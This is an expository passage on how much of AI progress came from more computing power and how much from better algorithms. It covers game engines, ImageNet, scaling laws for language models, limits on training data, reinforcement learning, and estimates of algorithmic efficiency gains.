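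In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched a program from the 1990s against a current version of Stockfish. The old program lost all 1,000 games, so he could not measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times the compute to play equally well, while affordable processors had become only about eight times as fast. He concluded that software accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the improvement over those eight years. All these games were very fast, so the share could differ at tournament speed.

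### Go before and after 2006

The method that worked in chess failed in Go, where two players place stones on a board to surround territory. After each player makes one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so the tree of possible positions becomes unmanageable much sooner. Positions in Go are also harder to score. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go the value of a group of stones may depend on a fight fifty moves later.

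Programmers instead turned good players' knowledge into patterns and rules for choosing moves. According to *The Curve of Capability*, an online essay, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s played no better on a faster processor. They finished applying their rules sooner but could not use the extra time to improve their play. The essay cites no source for this, but it fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in strength among chess programs, but only 49 percent among Go programs since 1990.

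In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which removed the need for a handwritten score. The program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

1. It follows the most promising moves found so far until it reaches a position it has not tried.
2. It adds that position to its tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves and sees who wins.
4. It records the result for every move along the path.

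To decide which move to try next, a common version gives each one a score:

score = wins ÷ tries + c × √(ln(total tries) ÷ tries)

The first part favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves the program has seldom tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 games from a position. It won 48 of the 80 games that began with move A and 8 of the 20 that began with move B. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the program tries B again in case it was unlucky. If B keeps losing, its score drops and the program returns to A.

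A faster computer now helps in two ways. More games make the estimates more accurate: with 100 random games, the typical error in a move's winning rate is 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. The program also spends the extra games mostly on the best moves, so its tree grows deeper where depth matters, and well-chosen moves replace random ones near the start of each game. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 246 Elo points for ten times the compute, almost the same as in chess. (Their figure covers all Go programs since 1990, not just those that use the new method.)

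For years, more computing power did little to improve Go programs, until someone found an algorithm that could use it. The algorithm's random games would have taken far longer on the machines of 1980, so faster computers probably made the idea more attractive, but programmers still had to think of it.

### From AlphaGo to Hex

AlphaGo, built by the Google company DeepMind, added neural networks to the search. One network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning, which made the random games less important. DeepMind first trained it on human games. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that it used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

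*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which relied less on people. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, the developers trained the network to imitate those moves, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It also needed only four of Google's AI chips to play, instead of 48.

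Much of the computation had moved from playing to training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its network still scored 3,055, not far below the program that had beaten the European champion. A commenter on Christiano's post says that KataGo, a free Go program, plays like a strong amateur on a single processor core while examining only one line of play per move. He says older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters.

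In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how reliably this kind of training turns compute into skill. He used AlphaGo Zero's general method to train many networks to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Ten times the training compute raised a network's rating by about 500 Elo points, until it played perfectly. Each time the board grew one cell wider, perfect play required about seven times as much compute. The pattern was so regular that Jones could predict results on larger boards from experiments on small ones, which needed less compute.

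The rules of all these games determine who won, so they provide a perfect check on the result. A program can also get unlimited practice by playing against itself. A faster computer therefore gives the program more experience as well as faster thinking, whereas it would not give more experience to someone learning to treat patients.

### What the 2012 vision result depended on

Computer vision had no such supply of practice. The breakthrough came in 2012, in a contest to recognize what was in photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Programs could make five guesses for each photograph. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported that their program had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

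Their network, later known as AlexNet, was mostly built from old ideas. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a similar design in 1980, and Yann LeCun had trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. These networks detect the same small patterns, such as edges, everywhere in a picture and combine them into larger ones. The team added newer techniques, including a simpler rule for when an artificial neuron responds. That rule made one test network learn six times faster.

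The old ideas now had enough computing power. The team trained the network on two gaming graphics cards for five to six days, using about 5×10^17 FLOP. A computer running a million instructions per second, the kind AI researchers were still using in 1990, would have needed about 16,000 years. The cards' memory limited the network's size, and the team expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

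The bigger datasets were essential too. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built ImageNet by paying people online to label millions of pictures, and the contest provided 1.2 million of them for training. That was barely enough, because the network had 60 million adjustable numbers and tended to memorize its examples. Its designers cropped and mirrored the pictures to create more, and randomly switched off neurons during training. Training the same network for another month on the same pictures would probably have improved it little.

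The losing teams had the same labeled pictures and could have bought the same graphics cards, but they lacked a method that improved with both. The ImageNet result therefore supports the weak reading most clearly, because the winning method already existed but needed both more computing power and the labels to succeed. The result also gives the strict reading some support, since researchers who dismissed neural networks in the 1990s had judged them on machines that were far too slow.

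### Exponentially more compute for steady gains

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relationship outside games, in three fields where better predictions are worth a lot of money.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Share of variation that compute accounts for | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
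| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| BP's exploratory oil wells at sea | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

In every case, compute had to multiply for performance to rise by a fixed amount. Forecasters who have already cut their error by a third of a degree need ten times as much compute to cut it by another third of a degree, and a hundred times as much to cut it by another two thirds of a degree.

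The shares in the third column probably overstate compute's contribution. Newer machines usually run newer software, so a comparison over time attributes some of the benefit of better methods to hardware. The chess figures also measure computing power by positions examined per second, which better programming can increase. That helps explain how compute can account for 88 percent of the variation while Hippke credits software with at least half of Stockfish's recent progress. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. They argue that the power itself matters, because engineers test its effect directly before they buy larger machines.

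The evidence for some rows is also much stronger than for others. The protein result is based on five systems. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would by itself raise its success rate by about 230 percentage points. The estimate is plausible only because the researchers also calculate that drilling became harder every year, which lowered the success rate by 14 points annually.

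Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses these results to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He reasons that if exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains in performance, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

Thorstad reports the finding correctly, but whether the improvement is linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure odds on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, so those odds have grown exponentially as chess programs improved. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and these odds are one. The protein score cannot grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100. His more cautious claim, that performance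 rises less than proportionally with compute, holds for chess, since ten times the compute multiplies the odds by only four.

Neither scale measures how useful a gain is. A chess player who already beats a beginner 1,000 times out of 1,001 gains almost nothing from better odds, while a temperature forecast that is more accurate by a third of a degree can save a crop from frost. Thorstad's discussion of these results leaves out the paper's other main finding, that compute accounts for about half or more of the variation in performance. The evidence gives reason to doubt sudden explosions in ability, but it also suggests that people who kept multiplying their computing power got steady improvements for decades.

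### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that take advantage of increasing computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

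Sutton advises choosing algorithms, such as search and learning, that keep improving as computers do. Hippke describes him as valuing clever algorithms at a factor of two or less, but the essay gives no such figure and does not claim that algorithms hardly matter. The history of Go supports Sutton's advice very well. Programs full of expert rules stalled, and AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor after the developers removed human games from the training. But the advice is much easier to apply in hindsight. A Go programmer following it in 2000 would have used search, and the only well-developed kind of search did not work for Go.

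The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Engineers designed vision networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need much more computation. People also chose the network's structure, labeled the examples and designed the chips. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all this work and the energy used, and he noted that Moore's law was slowing.

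A test of his vision example came soon afterward. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) trained networks that had much less of this built-in knowledge. The networks did somewhat worse than the usual design when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but matched or beat it when trained on 300 million. Learning could replace the engineers' knowledge, as Sutton had argued, but it took a couple of hundred times as many labeled pictures, which supports Brooks's point that doing so would require a great deal of resources.

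Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, though many people consider them the best one. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation but said that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge through text. In his view, they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and they don't go on learning from their own experience as an animal does. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another case of his lesson, in which a method that relies on human knowledge loses to a more general one.

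His objection is strongest for models that only imitate text. Developers now also train language models by rewarding correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. But that training still starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves.

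## What more training compute has done for language models

Language models are the best evidence that training compute by itself can make a program more capable. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI built a series of language models using much the same method and increasing amounts of compute, and each could do things the previous one could not. Since then, developers have made much of their progress in other ways, so the later record is harder to interpret.

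### Predicting the next word

Developers train a language model to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 2.30 for 10 percent and 4.61 for 1 percent. The average penalty is called the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of text to make the right tokens more probable.

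In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presents a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary skeptic over whether learning to predict words teaches a program anything useful. The believer argues that good predictions require some grasp of the subject, so a program that can predict the next paragraph of a book on evolution must have learned some of the theory. The skeptic replies that models already predict the next word better than people do, and asks whether getting even better at it brings them any closer to general intelligence.

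### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how the loss depends on size and data. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The team fitted this scaling law to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

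Researchers at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the model's parameters during training. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for every run, so short runs performed worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length.

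"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" advised using the same compute to train smaller models on more text. It tested this advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

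The advice has held up better than the formula's original constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

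One of the lead authors confirmed that the first team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants give about 20. They are still less certain than their decimal places suggest, as B has a standard error of 1,293.

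The best number of training tokens per parameter barely changes as compute budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected constants, that power is about −0.025, so ten times the compute lowers the ratio by only about 6 percent.

### What ten times the compute buys

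Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla and gets ten times as much compute. The corrected formula gives these results:

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
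| All on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| All on text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 |

The equal split is best, but it lowers the loss by less than 3 percent. The typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. But the loss above the floor E, the only part that can be reduced, falls by a third.

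*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that, under the earlier OpenAI law, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. It says the law has been influential because it holds regularly over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use cheaper models to predict how an expensive one will turn out. According to Patel, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance this way from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute.

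### What the formula leaves out

A language model's loss is only an indirect measure of its usefulness, because it averages over every token, and most tokens, such as the "of" in "because of", have little to do with whether an answer is right. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless found that models with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks, whether they were trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. The models had at most 600 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

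Even if a lower loss reliably means a better model, the formula doesn't predict which abilities that model will have. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" what the company's models would be able to do at each level of loss.

The formula also applies to only one family of methods. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that changing the data or the training procedure can change the curve itself, and that forecasts get less certain the further they reach beyond the models already trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of what researchers have measured rather than universal theorems.

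In 2023, Patel's skeptic extended the scaling curves and estimated that training an AI to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP, which Colossus 2 would need about a million years to perform. By August 2026, 6 percent of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A contribution is less than a whole paper, but the estimate still looks far too high. The skeptic assumed that developers would keep training models the way they trained GPT-4, but they changed their methods.

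### When the text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the model never reads the same text twice. If fresh text is limited, more compute soon stops helping. By the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892. Using 100 times Chinchilla's compute to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much fresh text would give a slightly lower loss, 1.886.

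The imaginary machine, a trillion times faster, would reach this limit immediately. To use its power well, it would need a million times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on, or 1.4 quintillion tokens. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of good human-written text exist and that developers will use them up sometime between 2026 and 2032. The machine would need almost 5,000 times that amount.

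A rough calculation gives a date inside that range. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2.7×10^28 FLOP. That is 54 times the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers use all of it to train on text, they will run out of text around the end of 2027. Training on all the text four times, which works nearly as well as using new text, would delay this by less than two years. Developers who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, will run out sooner.

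*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out a later version of the formula that accounts for repeated data. It replaces the number of tokens with an effective number, in which each further reading of the same data counts for less.

In 2023 Patel's skeptic expected good text to run out the following year and doubted that anything could replace it. The believer thought models would write their own training material. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Patel that data would probably not be a blocker, but declined to say why. The skeptic was wrong about the date, and developers now train models on text written by models, called synthetic data. Published tests suggest that synthetic data makes a fixed stock of text go further but doesn't remove the limit. At fivefold growth a year, the 1.8-fold gain in the Stanford follow-up would be used up in well under a year.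 The large companies may have better methods, but they publish little about them.

Reinforcement learning is the other replacement for text. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers rather than more human writing, so it works best in fields such as mathematics and programming.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

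OpenAI increased the compute for each new generation of GPT about a hundredfold. In Pachocki's view, GPT-2, from 2019, was arguably the first model to consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the original ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-4, from 2023, could often work through a problem step by step.

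The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that training compute grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He attributes the models' new abilities to doing "more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales" rather than to scientific breakthroughs.

The growth of language models is the strongest evidence in the history of AI that computing power by itself could produce useful intelligence. Models trained with a known method and more compute acquired abilities that nobody had programmed into them. But they also needed more text, and OpenAI improved its methods along the way.

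### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4. OpenAI trained it across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, the company charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, and ten times as much per output token.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic and saw this as a disaster.

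The scaling trend had not broken, though. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight models in Meta's Llama 3 family to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with compute. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta had released them all within eight months, so differences in method should have been small. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicts for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. But people were used to about a hundredfold increase from one GPT to the next, and by 2025 customers could get gains similar to GPT-4.5's for less money.

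Developers have improved language models through post-training, which covers everything they do to a model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was stronger than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train.

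Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

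GPT-5 is good evidence that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because finding the new techniques took a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found from press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training finished models or serving customers. This fits the view that researchers use abundant compute to look for better methods.

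### How much a model learns from reinforcement learning

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can take over from pre-training for long. He argues this by comparing how much information each method gives the model for the same amount of computation.

In pre-training, every token is a lesson. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 65,000 takes 16 bits of information, but a trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token. (Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 converts to 2.8 bits.) In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries this many bits on average:

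information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and none if it always fails. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training. Tasks that take a person an hour or two may need a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about 3 million. Ord gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 1,000,000 for this ratio.

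The calculation is sound, but as Ord himself says, it sets a limit on how much a model could learn and doesn't measure how useful that learning is. One bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than the exact wording of a thousand careless internet comments, and a score for partial success could carry more than one bit. In Epoch AI's example, $2 million of post-training replaces $180 million of pre-training, which would be impossible if every bit were equally useful.

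Much of that success depends on pre-training. A model that never solves a problem learns nothing from trying, so it must already have learned enough from text to succeed occasionally. Patel's believer said in 2023 that rewarding the one attempt in a hundred that works would raise the success rate to ten in a hundred and then to 90.

A bigger concern is that reinforcement learning's disadvantage may grow, making each further improvement harder. Ord expects tasks to keep getting longer, so each bit of information will take more compute to learn. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning begins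 at 1 percent of the training budget and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites, it matches pre-training in eight months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

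Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning deepens models' abilities but narrows their range. Pre-training covers every subject people write about, so early GPT models had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. He expects fewer such surprises from models trained by reinforcement learning on selected tasks.

### The models of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, so Astra's four-point lead over Sol is about three and a half months of progress. Astra leads in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering, by 167 to 164. A separate analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of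 capability, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from larger training runs. As of late November 2026, no public estimate appears to exist for the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. In 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Some older figures are little more than guesses, such as Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which it labels speculative.

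In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on its own internal code. Pachocki gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the best recent models. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for a model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says that model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

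Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, so post-training and reasoning must have produced most of the improvement. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that help with the work.

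Some of the flat stretch may be an artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so a better model can have the same loss per token. Ord has also raised the possibility of a measurement error, which Mowshowitz doubts. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens and had permission to use the same test, reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests at least one other company is now at a similar level, but it isn't evidence about the shape of OpenAI's curve.

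Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this measure, because he thinks a lower loss is the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects more of them at a loss of about 0.7. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and ability have improved together, but points out that nearly everything else about the models was improving too, so the drop in loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and still works mostly with a Claude model. His experience suggests that a model can be better at prediction and yet less useful. That is one user's opinion, but it is about usefulness, which neither the loss nor the index measures.

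### The dispute over scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now thinks that scale alone is no longer enough. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field has returned to research, "just with big computers". His main reason, given in an interview with Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". A person can apply a lesson from a few examples to situations that look quite different, whereas a model may need a huge number and still fail on a small variation.

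Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, has argued since ChatGPT appeared that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called his opinion more or less the consensus.

In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman calls betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided" and cites an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture. He also admits that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgment. On another occasion, he bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling would not lead to human-level AI, takes this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes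 that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. But Altman can consistently expect larger models to keep improving and also hope for a better design, particularly since he wants AI to help find it.

Sutskever and Altman disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want new ideas as well as large computers, and they differ mostly over how far the current method will go without those ideas. LeCun's claim is harder to test, because a language model that learns from practice with a verifier already does more than imitate text. If such a model reached human level, people could argue over whether scaling had done it.

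The results so far suggest that scaling is more likely to keep working than to stop. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, although some leading researchers have left the large companies to develop alternatives. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. That is only weak evidence about training, because the data centers this spending pays for also serve customers, whose demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

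## How progress divides between compute and algorithms

Developers of language models have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a newer model may be better because of either or both. The cleanest test would be to train a model with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2023, but few people would spend so much on an outdated method. Researchers instead use statistics to estimate how much each contributed, based on the models that developers have trained.

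### Progress that compute does not explain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same few collections of text. They started from the scaling law in which loss falls as a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increase. They then let both count for more each year:

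effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

The formula therefore counts a 2020 model as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model of the same actual size. The team chose the values of a and b that best fit the results. These two numbers reflect any improvement that size and text cannot explain, and the researchers interpret this as algorithmic progress. It also includes gains from cleaner training data, which the method cannot separate from gains due to better algorithms.

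The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means efficiency grew 2.7-fold each year, which people usually round to threefold.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and compute fivefold. After one year, a developer has five times the compute, and each unit achieves what three did before. The new model is as good as one made with the old methods and 15 times the original compute. Forecasters call this combined measure effective compute. After three years, compute has grown 125-fold, efficiency 27-fold and effective compute 3,375-fold.

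Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by orders of magnitude. Fivefold growth in compute is 0.70 of an order of magnitude and threefold growth from better methods is 0.48, so 59 percent of the credit goes to compute and 41 percent to better methods. If this developer's compute stopped growing, better methods would take about a year and a half to replace one year's growth in compute.

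Ho and colleagues estimated that compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, and that better methods had the effect of a further 22,000-fold increase. Compute therefore contributed slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. They also averaged what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added, and found that compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the yearly rate over the whole period, and the team warns that its data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

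A more serious problem is that newer models are usually also larger. If the formula slightly underestimates the effect of extra compute, it attributes the difference to the passage of time. The formula also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author, calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Even so, Whitfill and two colleagues also estimate threefold growth a year, with a range from twofold to 40-fold.

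### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

Loss on old collections of text is a narrow measure, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy, so the paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. In the paper's formula, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. The scale makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

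They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much adding compute improves a model's capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from families of similar models and then calculated how fast b rose over time. Suppose, for illustration, that b rises by 0.4 a year. If ten times the compute adds 0.5 to a model's capability, a year of better methods improves capability as much as using 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6, times the compute. If ten times the compute adds only 0.25, the same improvement in methods is equivalent to using about 40 times the compute.

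The real estimate of k depends on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The main result is a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, but the gain ranges from twofold to 50-fold depending on the model family.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once one model has reached it, a question that is easier to answer from public data. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had needed less compute than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights falls about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20-fold,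 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

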